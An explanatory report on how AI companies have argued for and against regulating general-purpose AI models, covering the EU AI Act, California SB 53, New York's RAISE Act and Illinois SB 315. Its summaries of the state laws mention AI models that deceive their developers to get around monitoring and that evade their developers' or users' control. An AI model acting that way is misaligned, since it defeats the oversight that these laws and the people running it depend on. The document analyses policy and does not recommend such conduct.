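# How AI companies argue for and against regulating the development of general-purpose AI models

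## The rules in dispute and the reasons given for them

A general-purpose AI model is software that can write, translate, program, answer questions and do many other tasks, and that other companies can build into their own products. ChatGPT and Claude run on such models. A small number of companies build the most capable ones, known as frontier models. The European Union placed legal duties on these companies in its AI Act of 2024, and California, New York and Illinois followed in 2025 and 2026. AI companies, their investors and their trade groups have argued both for and against such rules, and several have switched from one position to the other.

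The legal definitions are based on breadth. In the California statute, which AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) reproduces in full, a "foundation model" (another name for a general-purpose model) is trained on a broad data set, designed for general output, and adaptable to a wide range of distinct tasks. The European Commission, which enforces the AI Act's rules on these models, also uses a computing threshold. Under its *General FAQ*, a model normally counts as general-purpose if its training took more than 10^23 arithmetic operations and it can generate language, or turn text into images or video. A model trained with that much computing typically has one billion parameters, which is small by current standards.

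### Training and deployment

Developers train a model by running it on huge quantities of data and adjusting its internal numbers, called weights, to improve its outputs. They then refine it with further training. Lawmakers measure this computation in FLOP, the number of individual arithmetic operations. Some laws apply only above a certain count, called a compute threshold. California's threshold is 10^26 FLOP, counting both the original training and the refinement.

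Deployment comes after development. SB 53 defines it as making a model available to a third party, except for development or evaluation, so a company that sends its model to an outside tester has not yet deployed it. Between the two stages, the company's own staff may be using the model for their work.

A law can apply when a model is trained or when it is deployed. If it applies to training based on computing power, a company can tell early whether it is covered, because it knows roughly how much it will use before it starts. But legislators are worried about what the model can do, and computing power is only a proxy for that. Even ARI's *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier*, a proposal for binding federal rules from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, calls compute an imperfect proxy, because better algorithms let developers reach the same performance with less of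 it. A law that applies only at deployment doesn't restrict research and takes effect when the public first gets access to the model, but it misses anything that happens earlier.

In practice the laws mix the two. The AI Act covers models on the EU market, and IAPP's *Top 10 operational impacts of the EU AI Act* says it excludes research, development and prototyping before a model reaches the market. But a company must notify the Commission within two weeks of a model meeting the higher EU threshold of 10^25 FLOP, or of learning that it will, which can happen during training. The Commission also interprets "market" to include some internal use, such as a model that runs processes essential to a service for outside customers. SB 53 applies earlier, since its definition of a developer includes anyone who has begun training a model above its threshold. Large developers must also send the state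 summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, normally every three months.

### Six duties, from the mildest to the strictest

1. Publish a safety framework. The developer writes down which abilities it would regard as dangerous, how it will look for them and what it will do if it finds them. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a survey by a research organisation that evaluates AI models, lists twelve companies that had published one voluntarily by December 2025. Under SB 53 a large developer must also follow its framework, and the state can seek a penalty if it does not. The developer still chooses most of the content, and can rewrite it so long as it publishes any material change, with a justification, within 30 days.

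2. Report incidents. The state laws list four kinds of "critical safety incident": harm from a catastrophic risk, loss of control that kills or injures, theft of or tampering with a model's weights that kills or injures, and a model that deceives its developer to get around monitoring, outside a test, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. Only the deception case requires no harm. On this wording, a thief who copies the weights and has not yet hurt anyone with them does not trigger a report.

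3. Test for severe risks. The AI Act demands this directly for the most capable models, including adversarial testing, in which testers try to make the model misbehave. The state laws come at it sideways. A large developer must explain in its framework how it assesses catastrophic risks, and must publish a summary of the assessments and their results no later than the model's release.

4. Admit outside auditors. An outsider can test the model itself, or can check whether the developer kept its own rules. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, better known as SB 315, requires a yearly check on compliance. The auditor may have no financial interest in the developer, the fee may not depend on the findings, and the developer must open its unredacted documents. Whether the framework was any good to begin with is a separate matter, and ARI would leave that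 judgment to the government alone.

5. Obtain certification or approval before release. Here somebody outside the company can say no. OpenAI openly advocated licences for powerful models in 2023, as CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of nine regulatory schemes by a Washington think tank, recalls. A US executive order of June 2026 set up a voluntary relative of this duty, in which companies may give the federal government access to a model before they deploy it.

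6. Limit the pace of development. A government could cap training runs, order a halt, or make companies slow down until safety work catches up. Companies have written a private version for themselves: METR found conditions for halting development in eight of the twelve published policies. ARI proposes an emergency power to stop a dangerous model's development, which would lapse after 72 hours unless the government went to court. That would stop one developer in an emergency. A rule on the speed of the whole field would go a good deal further.

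### What the laws now require

The table compares the AI Act and the three state laws on these duties. The New York column uses the amended text in the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*.

| | EU AI Act | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whom it covers | Basic duties: general-purpose models, from about 10^23 FLOP. Added duties: models with systemic risk, presumed above 10^25 FLOP | Developers of models above 10^26 FLOP; most duties only if yearly revenue exceeds $500 million | As California | As California |
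| 1. Safety framework | Assess and mitigate systemic risks; keep documentation for the authorities | Publish, follow and review yearly | As California | As California, from January 2028 |
| 2. Incident reports | Without undue delay | 15 days; 24 hours if there is imminent danger to life | 72 hours; 24 hours if there is imminent danger to life | As New York |
| 3. Tests for severe risks | Required | Through the developer's own framework, with published summaries | As California | As California |
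| 4. Outside audit | Not compulsory under the Act | Optional; disclose any outside evaluators' role | As California | Yearly, from January 2028 |
| 5. Approval before release | None; notify the Commission | None | None; file a disclosure statement | None; file a disclosure statement |
| 6. Limit on pace | None | None | None | None |
| Highest penalty for breach of the main duties | Fines, since August 2026 | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million per later violation | As New York |
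| Start | August 2025 | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027 |

None of the four includes duty 5. New York and Illinois come closest, because a large developer may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in either state without a disclosure statement. But the statement covers owners, addresses and contacts, so it serves to register companies and does not address how safe a model is.

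The state laws look alike because their drafters worked from what Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) calls a "core regulatory template". California went first. Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 53 on 29 September 2025, a year after vetoing the stricter SB 1047. An analysis for the California State Assembly said the new bill took a "very light-touch approach" built on transparency. New York's governor signed the RAISE Act that December and an amended version on 27 March 2026, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. Illinois enacted the third law on 6 July 2026 and became the first state to require outside audits, according to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026). LegiScan's *IL SB0315* records votes of 52 to 5 in the Illinois Senate and 110 to 0 in the House.

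Governments bargained harder over the EU duties. Companies can follow a voluntary Code of Practice to show that they comply. When the EU postponed other parts of the AI Act in July 2026, it left the provisions on general-purpose models on schedule, as the lawyer Sarah Pearce explained.

Each state law requires developers that train a model using more than 10^26 FLOP to publish basic facts about each model, report incidents and avoid misleading statements about catastrophic risk. Those with revenue above $500 million, called "large frontier developers", must also write a framework, summarise their risk assessments and, in Illinois, hire an auditor. A $1 million penalty is 0.2% of a year's revenue for the smallest of these large developers. It is negligible for the biggest, and bad publicity may well deter them more.

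The EU's upper threshold covers more models because, at 10^25 FLOP, it is a tenth of the American figure. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold if it matches the most advanced ones, and a company whose model is above it can argue that the model should not be included. Using estimates by the research group Epoch AI, CSIS counted three models above 10^26 FLOP in May 2026 and around fifteen more between 10^25 and 10^26. Bertuzzi (2026), in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, reported in April that tens of models would probably pass the EU threshold within months, and the European Commission's *General-purpose AI obligations under the AI Act* describes the threshold as under review. California requires a yearly review of its own definitions, with the first recommendations due by January 2027.

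The laws also differ over which harms matter. In all three states a catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that the developer's work on a frontier model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to more than $1 billion in property damage. The harm must come from a single incident, and the model must have done one of three things:

- given expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
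- carried out a cyberattack, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, with no meaningful human oversight;
- evaded the control of its developer or user.

The definition excludes harm from information that people could easily find elsewhere, harm from lawful activity of the federal government, and harm to which the model did not materially contribute. A thousand separate frauds of a million dollars each would also not qualify, because no single incident reaches the figure. A billion-dollar cyberattack in which a human hacker directed the model throughout would apparently not qualify either, because the model must have acted without meaningful oversight.

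The EU's term, systemic risk, sets no minimum number of deaths. It covers the large-scale effects that the most capable models could have on the European market, through their reach or through harm to public health, safety, security, fundamental rights or society. Guidance from the European Commission also includes loss of control over a model. A company could therefore have to address mass manipulation of voters as a systemic risk under EU law but have no duty to address it under the three state laws.

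### Five reasons for safety rules

Legislators in California and New York stated their reasons in findings at the start of their bills. Safety researchers and campaigners give other reasons, and some of the reasoning can only be inferred from what the laws require.

1. Developers know more than the public. A company can test its model for months before anyone outside sees it, and decides for itself what to publish. The New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), which carries the full findings, grants that the major developers already publish frameworks, but adds that not all of them provide information that is consistent and sufficient. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #63*, from a non-profit that supports such laws, makes the same point from the government's side: officials cannot track a risk if developers do not disclose what their systems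 can do. There is some evidence that the gap is real. CSIS cites a 2025 index by the Future of Life Institute, a campaigning group, in which only three of seven firms reported substantive testing for dangerous abilities linked to large-scale harm. This is the best documented of the five reasons, and it supports duties 1 to 4 quite directly. It does less for duties 5 and 6, because a government can be well informed without holding a veto.

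2. Harms fall on outsiders. The profits of a frontier model go to its developer, while the victims of a released pathogen or a failed power grid would mostly be people with no stake in the company. Economists call this an externality, and expect a firm to spend less on preventing such harm than society would want. A supporter of the Illinois law, whom the Daily Herald quoted at the signing, warned against letting a few companies push the costs "onto ordinary people". One clause in the state laws fits this reasoning neatly: a fall in the value of shares does not count as property damage, so investors' losses can never make an event catastrophic. The reason does not by itself pick out these particular duties, though. Liability after the fact would also make developers pay for harm, at least where they had enough money to cover it.

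3. Dangerous abilities arise in training. A model that can help to build a weapon can do so as soon as training ends, whether or not the company ever sells it. Its staff can misuse it, a thief can copy it, and the model itself might act in ways nobody intended. ARI writes that models in internal use have already reached dangerous thresholds before any public release. OpenAI's own framework, in the version that METR quotes, requires safeguards during development for models at its highest danger level, whatever the plans for deployment. A recent case gave the point some force in Washington. In April 2026 Anthropic restricted the release of a model called Mythos, which could reportedly find thousands of software vulnerabilities on its own, and CSIS describes how the White House then briefly considered reviewing such models before deployment. Anyone who accepts this reason will find a law that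 begins at the point of sale too late. How much too late depends on how likely theft, misuse by insiders and loss of control really are, which is one of the things the two sides dispute.

4. A release may be irreversible. A company that runs a model on its own servers can switch it off or add safeguards later. A company that publishes the weights cannot, because anyone may have kept a copy and stripped out the protections. Stolen weights raise the same problem. If a mistake cannot be undone, checks beforehand are worth more than penalties afterwards, and that makes this the natural argument for duty 5. It does not appear in the findings of SB 53 or the RAISE Act, but several provisions make most sense in its light. The state laws require large developers to explain how they secure unreleased weights, and the EU withdraws its exemptions for open-source models once a model poses systemic risk.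 The argument is much weaker for models that stay on their developer's servers, where ARI's proposed power to recall a deployed model could actually work.

5. Competition punishes caution. Suppose that one company spends three extra months on testing and its rivals do not. The rivals win the customers, and the careful company has less money and influence the next time round. Each might prefer that all of them tested longer, yet none wants to go first. A rule that binds everyone removes the penalty. ARI comes close to this when it complains that developers can now revise their safety commitments at will, and proposes a federal floor below which none may slip. State legislators did not give it as a reason. Their findings mention competition only as something that transparency will improve. The argument also has a weak joint, which is the word "everyone": if the rule binds American companies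 and a foreign rival ignores it, the penalty for caution comes back in another form. It is nonetheless the only one of the five that leads straight to duty 6, since a company that fears being overtaken has little reason to slow down alone.

### Who "industry" is

Companies meet these rules from very different positions, and a sentence that begins "industry opposes" usually hides a disagreement.

Closed-model labs such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind sell access to their leading models but keep the weights private. They are the main targets of every law in the table. They have compliance staff, and most have already written a framework, so a duty to publish one is a small burden, while an outside veto over a launch could be a large one. Open-weight developers, such as the Chinese company DeepSeek, give the weights away. They lose control of a model once they release it, so any duty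 to monitor, recall or shut it down later is hard or impossible for them to meet.

Chip makers, especially Nvidia, earn more when others train more and larger models. Disclosure rules barely affect them, but a limit on training would reduce their sales. Operators of computing clusters have a similar interest, and SB 1047 would have imposed duties on them directly. Investors hold shares in labs, start-ups or both, so what a venture capital firm such as Andreessen Horowitz wants from a law depends on which of its companies the law would cover.

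Most start-ups build on models that others trained. The state laws don't cover them, and in the EU a company that modifies an existing model takes on a provider's duties only if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute. These start-ups mostly worry that legislators will lower the thresholds, or that the models they depend on will become more expensive or disappear. Trade associations represent mixes of all these groups and need positions their members can accept, so an association's letter is a poor guide to what any one member thinks.

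The categories also overlap. Nvidia sells chips and has published a safety framework for its own models. Amazon and Google build models, design chips and rent out computing power, and both have invested in Anthropic, so a single rule can help one part of their business and hurt another.

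## Should the law cover models or only their uses?

Chip makers, labs and investors want different things from AI law, but many of them have argued that the law should regulate what people do with AI and not how models are built. This argument has five steps.

1. A general-purpose model has no single purpose. The same model can draft a wedding speech and screen job applicants.
2. Harm arises in particular uses. The speech hurts nobody, while the screening may shut people out of work unfairly.
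3. The business that puts the model to a use, called the deployer, knows what that use is. The developer often doesn't.
4. Legal duties should fall on whoever can foresee the harm and prevent it.
5. So the duties belong on uses, and not on development.

Yann LeCun, then Facebook's chief AI scientist, favoured "regulating a particular application rather than a technology" in an interview in The Star, *Facebook AI guru says regulate its use, not the tech* (2021). At a meeting in March 2023, Microsoft asked the European Commission to focus on "the risk of the applications and not on the technology", according to minutes in *Byte by byte* (2023), an investigation by Corporate Europe Observatory, which campaigns against corporate lobbying.

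Andrew Ng, a machine-learning researcher who invests in AI start-ups, gave the US Senate the best-known analogy for regulating uses rather than models. In *Written Statement of Andrew Ng*, he wrote that an electric motor is a technology, while a blender or a car is an application. Both a 2-horsepower and a 100-horsepower motor can run machinery in a weapons lab, so he argued that the law should regulate weapons, not motors. He was arguing against compute thresholds, which he thought made as much sense as a horsepower threshold.

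The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz (a16z) argues that the law should regulate how AI is used, not how it is developed. In *Regulate AI Use, Not AI Development*, Perault (2025) pointed out that the law punishes a person who attacks someone with a hammer but has no special rules for making hammers. Lawmakers likewise left the internet's basic protocols alone and held websites and users responsible. In *A guide to crafting a liability regime*, a16z calls regulating development "a bank shot", meaning an indirect approach, and argues that a government that wants less fraud should prosecute fraudsters rather than require every toolmaker to write an assessment of how a fraudster might use the tool.

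The people making this argument have money at stake, but the argument doesn't depend on that. The essay *How should AI be regulated?* notes that Arvind Narayanan, an academic computer scientist sceptical of the industry's promises, has argued along similar lines. A rule about uses can also cover harms that a compute threshold misses. A small, cheap model that rejects job applicants because of their age does harm however little computing went into it, and only a rule about hiring will catch it.

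### The AI Act negotiations, 2021 to 2023

The EU at first agreed with the companies that the law should cover only uses. The Commission's April 2021 proposal put its strict duties on "high-risk" systems. It defined these by context of use, such as immigration, education or critical infrastructure, according to *General Purpose AI systems in the AI Act* (2023). The Commission saw no need even to define general-purpose AI, "as only high-risk use is regulated", according to minutes obtained by Schyns (2023) and quoted in *The Lobbying Ghost in the Machine*, an earlier Corporate Europe Observatory report.

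National governments, which negotiate through the Council of the EU, were less sure. A Council draft brought general-purpose AI into the law's text in November 2021. In 2022 France, which then chaired the Council, proposed that providers of such systems carry out their own conformity assessments, under lighter rules than those for high-risk systems.

The companies objected at once. Google told the Commission that the French text "completely shifts the burden to GPAI [general-purpose AI] providers" and that some duties would be difficult or impossible to meet. Microsoft wrote to the next Council presidency that the Act needed no section on general-purpose AI at all. In September 2022, ten trade associations made the same request in a statement led by BSA (2022), the software industry's lobby group.

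OpenAI sent EU officials a white paper that month. "By itself, GPT-3 is not a high-risk system," OpenAI wrote of the language model that preceded ChatGPT, though it granted that customers could put the model to high-risk uses. For example, it would not support a customer who used GPT-3 to decide who was eligible for a job, but it might support one who used it to suggest wording for a job advert that a person then reviewed. OpenAI said it could enforce this distinction because customers reached GPT-3 through its own servers, where it could vet sign-ups and stop repeated abuse. This defends OpenAI's conduct well but counts against step 3, because a developer that watches its customers this closely does know a lot about how they use its model.

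The white paper also contained a better objection, that the French draft discouraged providers from looking for misuse. The draft exempted a provider that ruled out high-risk uses in its instructions, but withdrew the exemption if the provider had reason to expect misuse. OpenAI proposed exempting only providers that excluded high-risk uses, checked periodically for misuse and took reasonable steps against it.

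The white paper became public in June 2023 through *OpenAI Lobbied the E.U. to Water Down AI Regulation*, a TIME article (Perrigo, 2023). By then the European Parliament had dropped an amendment that OpenAI opposed, which would have classed systems as high-risk if their text could pass for a human's. "They got what they asked for," said Sarah Chander of the campaign group European Digital Rights. OpenAI replied that policymakers had asked for its views, and that it supported the separate category of "foundation models" that Parliament adopted instead. The white paper's influence is hard to judge, since Google and Microsoft were pressing for similar changes and some conservative members of Parliament also thought the high-risk label too broad.

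Parliament's June 2023 position nonetheless covered models themselves. Its Article 28b would require the provider of a foundation model to show how it dealt with reasonably foreseeable risks to health, safety, fundamental rights, the environment and democracy. The companies now had to argue about which duties the law should impose and on whom.

Microsoft's September 2023 recommendations, *EU Artificial Intelligence Act*, show the change. Microsoft preferred Parliament's approach to the Council's and accepted a duty to give customers technical documentation. But it argued that model providers "will not be able to reasonably foresee many of the specific use-cases", and asked for the wording to change from "reasonably foreseeable" risks to "identified" risks. A developer that never looked for risks would not have identified any, so the new wording would give developers a reason not to look.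 OpenAI had warned of this incentive a year before.

In October Spain, by then chairing the Council, suggested three tiers. According to Hub France IA (2023), a French industry association, all foundation models would have transparency duties, "very capable" models would have more, with capability measured by computing power, and a third tier would cover systems with very many users. Google's *Considerations regarding a tiered approach for foundation models and general purpose AI* (2023) asked the EU to regulate only high-risk applications, alongside a code of practice for developers of the most advanced models. Google wanted the details of the code left to voluntary arrangements. Corporate Europe Observatory reported that Google wanted the tier for advanced models rejected, but in this paper Google asked for the tier based on user numbers to be rejected, and said that any extra tier should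 depend on tested performance.

Google argued against counting users because a model with few users can still do great damage: "it is the a priori presence of harmful capabilities that drive risks". This comes close to giving up step 2, because a model has its capabilities before any deployer chooses a use. Google also recommended that regulators think of crash tests for cars, which test the car regardless of who later drives it. The claim that capabilities drive risk is hard to reconcile with the same paper's description of foundation models "of any capability" as presenting no concrete risk. Google needed the first claim to oppose a tier based on user numbers and the second to resist outside checks.

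### Mistral, Aleph Alpha and the three governments

American companies had led the debate until the autumn of 2023, when two European developers, Mistral in Paris and Aleph Alpha in Germany, pressed for lighter rules and found their governments receptive. Mistral was founded in May 2023 and raised €105 million within four weeks. Its adviser Cédric O, a former French digital minister, wrote that Parliament's text "de facto prohibits" European language models, and helped start an open letter against it that 150 companies signed. Aleph Alpha had just raised $500 million, and Germany's economy minister, Robert Habeck, was telling diplomats and industry that Europe's competitiveness depended on developing AI in Europe.

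Arthur Mensch, Mistral's chief executive, said, "We cannot regulate an engine devoid of usage" (quoted in Willison, 2023). He added that the law bans malware but does not regulate the programming language C, which criminals use to write it. However, aviation authorities certify aircraft engines separately from the aircraft that will carry them. Although the authorities know the engines will fly, the example shows that a regulator can test a component for dangerous faults without knowing each product that will contain it.

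The talks stalled on 10 November because France, Germany and Italy refused tighter rules for foundation models, as Verfassungsblog (2023) recounted. Parliament's negotiators walked out. The three governments then circulated a joint paper, quoted by TechInformed, which said the Act should regulate "the application of AI and not the technology as such". Developers would follow a code of conduct and publish data sheets giving their models' intended uses and the results of bias studies, according to Agence Europe's *France, Germany and Italy unite to oppose rules on foundation models*. The governments called this "mandatory self-regulation", but Euractiv's *France, Germany and Italy push for codes of conduct* (2023) reported that there would be no sanctions at first, which makes "mandatory" a doubtful description. Protecting national champions may have been a sound reason to want lighter rules,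 but it has no bearing on whether risks come from models or from uses.

The two sides agreed in December 2023 on the two tiers now in the Act, with basic duties for all general-purpose models and heavier ones for those with systemic risk. This rejected the companies' argument for regulating only uses, but they still gained a good deal from making it. Most models are exempt from the heavier duties. Microsoft had asked to delete the requirement for independent experts in Parliament's draft, and the final Act did not turn it into a compulsory audit. The final text is also close to Microsoft's suggestion in October that the Act cover only the most capable models.

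LeCun complained afterwards that the rules on foundation models had been "added late". The psychologist and AI critic Gary Marcus called this a lie in *Meta's Chief AI Officer is lying about the EU AI Act*. The record mostly supports Marcus. General-purpose AI had been in Council drafts for two years, although the tier based on computing power appeared only that autumn.

Industry had much more access than its critics throughout. Corporate Europe Observatory counted 97 meetings on AI between lobbyists and senior Commission officials in 2023. Of these, 84 were with companies and trade associations, and 12 were with civil society. These counts can't show which meeting changed which clause. The Future of Life Institute compared seven companies and found no public information about Anthropic's lobbying on the Act, so Anthropic may have lobbied quietly or not at all.

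### What a deployer can't do

The reply to this argument is that deployers know how they use a model, but they also need to understand the model itself to foresee harm.

A small recruitment firm can check whether its software rejects more women than men, but it can't inspect the developer's training data or retrain the model if the data are the cause. Mozilla (2022), which makes the Firefox browser, warned that EU drafts could leave compliance to small firms adapting these systems while relieving the original providers of some of the work. That outcome would be at odds with a16z's claim that regulating only uses protects start-ups. In *Call for better protections of people affected at the source* (2022), a group of non-profits asked for duties on the original providers before their systems reach the market. DIGITALEUROPE (2023), a trade association, wanted companies to divide responsibilities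 among themselves. Customers could try to get the information by contract, but a firm with ten staff has little bargaining power against Google.

A flaw in a model can also spread to every business that uses it. Training a leading model costs a great deal and running it for one more customer costs little, so Vipra and Korinek (2023), in *Market concentration implications of foundation models*, expected a few models to serve much of the economy. They warned of systemic risk if everyone relied on the same ones. Rules on each deployer miss this risk. Suppose that each of a thousand businesses has a 1% chance of a serious AI failure in a given year. If the failures are independent, about ten businesses fail in a typical year. If all thousand share a model and the fault lies in the model, they all fail together in one year out of 100 and none fail in the other 99. Each deployer's risk is the same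 in both cases, so only someone who looked at the model could notice the difference.

Some harms involve no regulated deployer. Someone who wants help making a weapon can ask an ordinary chatbot that no one deployed for that purpose, and a thief or an insider can misuse an unreleased model without anyone deploying it. Jeremie Harris, co-founder of the consultancy Gladstone AI, told Canadian legislators, in testimony published by openparliament.ca, that some risks "irreducibly, come from the model", and that nobody could count the uses of a system like ChatGPT, let alone regulate each one.

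Perault would answer that the user in such a case has committed a crime, and that prosecutors should pursue it. Prosecution works well for fraud but badly when the offender expects to die, can't be found, or has already killed so many people that no sentence would be proportionate. The hammer analogy fails here too, because a hammer's owner learns nothing from it. Ng argues instead that making a bioweapon takes difficult laboratory work that a chatbot can't do for anyone. If Ng is right about how little models help, the weapons argument is much weaker, though the points about small deployers and shared flaws would still hold.

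### One model, a thousand customers

Suppose a developer sells a model to a thousand businesses. Fifty use it in areas that the law treats as high-risk, such as hiring and lending, and the rest use it for purposes such as customer service and marketing. Nobody has noticed that, with the right prompts, the model can also plan an attack on the software that controls water plants.

Suppose a thousand businesses build products on the same model, and fifty of them use it in ways the law regulates. If the law covers only uses, those fifty must check their own systems, and the other 950 need not test anything. A bank will test whether its loan decisions are fair, but it has no reason to test whether the model can help plan an attack on a water plant. If a customer of a furniture shop gets such a plan from the shop's chatbot, neither the shop nor the developer has broken a rule. Legislators could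 order all thousand businesses to test for this ability. At $50,000 a test, the businesses would spend $50 million to find what the developer could have found for $50,000, and a business that found the problem could not repair the model for the other 999.

If the law covers the model, the developer tests it before release and can repair a fault once for every customer, but a fault the tests miss also reaches every customer. The developer's tests also would not reveal a problem that a customer creates later, for example if a bank combines the model with its own records in a way that penalises people from certain neighbourhoods.

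Each rule covers the case that the other misses. Steps 1 to 4 give good grounds for duties on uses, but the "not" in step 5 also requires the premise that developers can't foresee or prevent any serious harm themselves, and the water-plant case is a counterexample. The companies' remaining argument is that a duty on every general-purpose model would burden many harmless ones. A rule on models therefore needs some way to identify the few that could cause serious harm.

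### Google's two classes of harm

By 2026 Google had accepted much of this. In October 2023 it had told the EU to regulate general-purpose AI only in high-risk applications. Google's *A Pragmatic Approach to AI Governance in America* (June 2026) separates frontier models from "widely-deployed AI". For frontier models, Google proposes a special regime of safety standards, published frameworks and audits under a new industry-funded body that a federal agency would oversee. It would temporarily use 10^26 FLOP as the test of which models to cover, but it still considers compute a poor measure and wants a capability test to replace it.

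For everything else, Google still wants the law to address "outputs, not inputs", and says that whatever is illegal without AI is already illegal with it. It also asks for some new federal rules, including protections for children who use chatbots and watermarks on AI-generated media. Andreessen Horowitz has changed its position less. In its January 2026 podcast *How Should AI Be Regulated?*, the firm's policy staff still wanted rules on harmful uses, but none on development until people understand what risks AI adds.

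Gondwe (2026) criticises Google's division in *Google's AI Governance Plan Draws the Boundaries of What Counts as Harm*, arguing that it creates a new institution for cyberattacks and biological weapons but leaves slower harms to existing laws. Those laws look for a specific act, an identifiable victim and a responsible party. One of Gondwe's examples is a local newspaper that loses readers and advertising because chatbots summarise its reporting, though no single article is clearly copied. Another is a workplace where software ranks applicants, assigns shifts and recommends dismissals, decisions that each look minor but together change who holds power over whom.

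A newspaper can lose readers to a better competitor, which doesn't call for a regulator, and Gondwe doesn't say how the law should distinguish such losses from those that do. The criticism is stronger for harms that are already illegal but hard to trace. Article 28b would have required developers to look for risks to fundamental rights, and the EU's definition of systemic risk still includes those risks. Google's frontier standards would concentrate on cyberattacks and on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. If a thousand employers use a model that learned a bias in training, Google's plan would leave each of them responsible under employment law for a flaw that none of them can see.

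Relying on existing law also works only if that law is strong enough, and companies that wanted rules on uses have often worked to soften those too. In its white paper, OpenAI sought exceptions in education and employment. Uber objected to the EU treating all AI in employment as high-risk. Microsoft asked that companies not have to notify the authorities when they judged their own systems to be low-risk. In 2026 Parliament and the Council both backed delaying the rules on high-risk uses, to December 2027 for stand-alone systems and August 2028 for AI inside regulated products, according to the law firm A&O Shearman. The EU adopted a postponement in July. Campaigners blame company lobbying for the wider package that reopened the Act, in an analysis described in Business and Human Rights Centre's *NGOs accuse technology companies and associations of lobbying the EU*. The EU now enforces duties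 on general-purpose models but has postponed its main rules on high-risk uses, the reverse of what Google, Microsoft and OpenAI asked for in 2022.

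## Are catastrophic risks too speculative to regulate?

A law that singles out the most capable models rests on the belief that those models could do very serious harm. Many companies and investors have called that harm speculative, or "science fiction", and they have meant at least four different things:

1. The harm has not happened.
2. Nobody can measure how likely it is.
3. There is no believable way for it to happen.
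4. The risk is real, but nobody understands it well enough to write a good rule.

Each claim needs its own answer. One large accident would show that such harm can happen, but would give little evidence of how often to expect another. Someone who thinks such harm is impossible will never want a law, while someone who thinks the risk is real but vague may want one in two years.

### What companies and investors have argued

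In a July interview with Axios (2026), Jensen Huang, the chief executive of Nvidia, urged policymakers not to restrict AI over scenarios that have not materialised. A long record without accidents is good evidence of safety for a technology that stays the same, but weaker evidence for AI models, because each generation can do things that the last one could not.

In his June 2023 essay *Why AI Will Save the World*, Marc Andreessen, co-founder of Andreessen Horowitz, wrote that people who predict an AI catastrophe offer no testable hypothesis and cannot say what would prove them wrong. He also argued that it makes no sense to expect a machine to decide to kill people, because machines have no evolved drive to survive.

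Meta's Yann LeCun told the Financial Times in October 2023 that debating existential risk was premature until somebody could design a system that learns as well as a cat. TechRadar's *Don't be a doomer* reported that Huang made a similar point early in 2026, when he said that no researcher had "any reasonable ability to create god AI", meaning a system that fully understands language, molecules, proteins and physics. He may well have been right, but the state laws don't depend on anyone being able to build such a system, because a model doesn't need to master physics to break into a power company's computers.

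A more mixed group has complained that the risk is too vague. Andreessen Horowitz's policy staff made this complaint in January 2026 when they asked for rules on development to wait. In his 2024 veto message on SB 1047, Governor Newsom also asked for rules based on evidence. Anthropic, which has warned about catastrophic risk more than most companies, now says it once held a version of this view too.

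### The 2023 statement on extinction

The heads of the leading labs had by then publicly taken the opposite view to Andreessen and LeCun. In May 2023 the Center for AI Safety published a one-sentence statement that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority", alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Kevin Scott, Microsoft's chief technology officer, signed it, but LeCun did not.

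The statement gives no probability, describes no mechanism and proposes no law, so a company could sign it and still oppose every bill that followed. It is also weak evidence that extinction is likely, because it records opinions rather than measurements. But it does show that some people who understand the technology worry about the risk. Critics answer that the signatories had business reasons to make AI sound powerful, but several of them held these views before they had a commercial interest in AI.

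### Why Anthropic says it waited

In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, published in June 2026, Amodei explained why binding rules had seemed premature to him. By 2023, he wrote, Anthropic could see that AI might one day help to make biological weapons that threaten millions of people, or might misbehave on its own in ways that threaten humanity. But it did not know what form these dangers would take, how to test for them or how to reduce them. A law written then could have missed the main dangers while forcing companies to spend money on useless requirements.

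Amodei's evidence came from Anthropic's own voluntary safety policy. He wrote that if a company fixes a list of requirements for future models, those that turn out to matter very little can easily take up 95% of its compliance work, while some of the biggest risks aren't on the list. Statutes are also much harder to change than company policies. Anthropic therefore supported transparency laws, including SB 53, the RAISE Act and SB 315, which would produce evidence for stricter rules later.

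By June 2026, Amodei thought evidence of catastrophic risk had emerged. His clearest example was Claude Mythos Preview, whose release Anthropic had restricted in April. He called for mandatory outside testing and for the government to have the power to block releases.

Anthropic seems to have asked for strict rules, settled for transparency and then gone back to strict rules, rather than waiting for the facts as this history suggests. In July 2023 Amodei told a US Senate subcommittee that new models should have to pass safety tests before release, including tests by outsiders, and he compared the models to cars and aeroplanes. He asked for something close to this in 2026 and again used the comparison with aeroplanes. He did warn the senators that the science of testing was in its infancy, so the worry about vagueness was there from the start.

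Amodei's proposal also goes beyond the evidence from Mythos Preview, which concerned cyberattacks. He wants tests for biological weapons, loss of control and automated AI research as well, but he wrote only that biological risks "may soon follow".

### What happened in 2026

When Anthropic (2026) announced Mythos Preview in April, it reported that the model had found serious flaws in every major operating system and web browser. By late May, Anthropic and about 50 partner organisations had used it to find more than ten thousand such flaws, according to *Project Glasswing* (2026), Anthropic's update on its repair programme. Ticong (2026) reported in *Anthropic's Claude Mythos Flags 23K Potential Open-Source Security Flaws* that the model had flagged 23,019 possible flaws in open-source software and rated 6,202 of them high or critical in severity. Anthropic and outside security firms had checked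 only some of these, so both open-source totals include unconfirmed findings.

Finding a flaw harms nobody, and the programme was meant to get flaws fixed, but repair has been slow. By 2 November, Anthropic (2026) had reported 5,087 flaws to the maintainers of 680 open-source projects and knew of patches for 629, or about 12%. An attacker with a comparable model could look for the rest.

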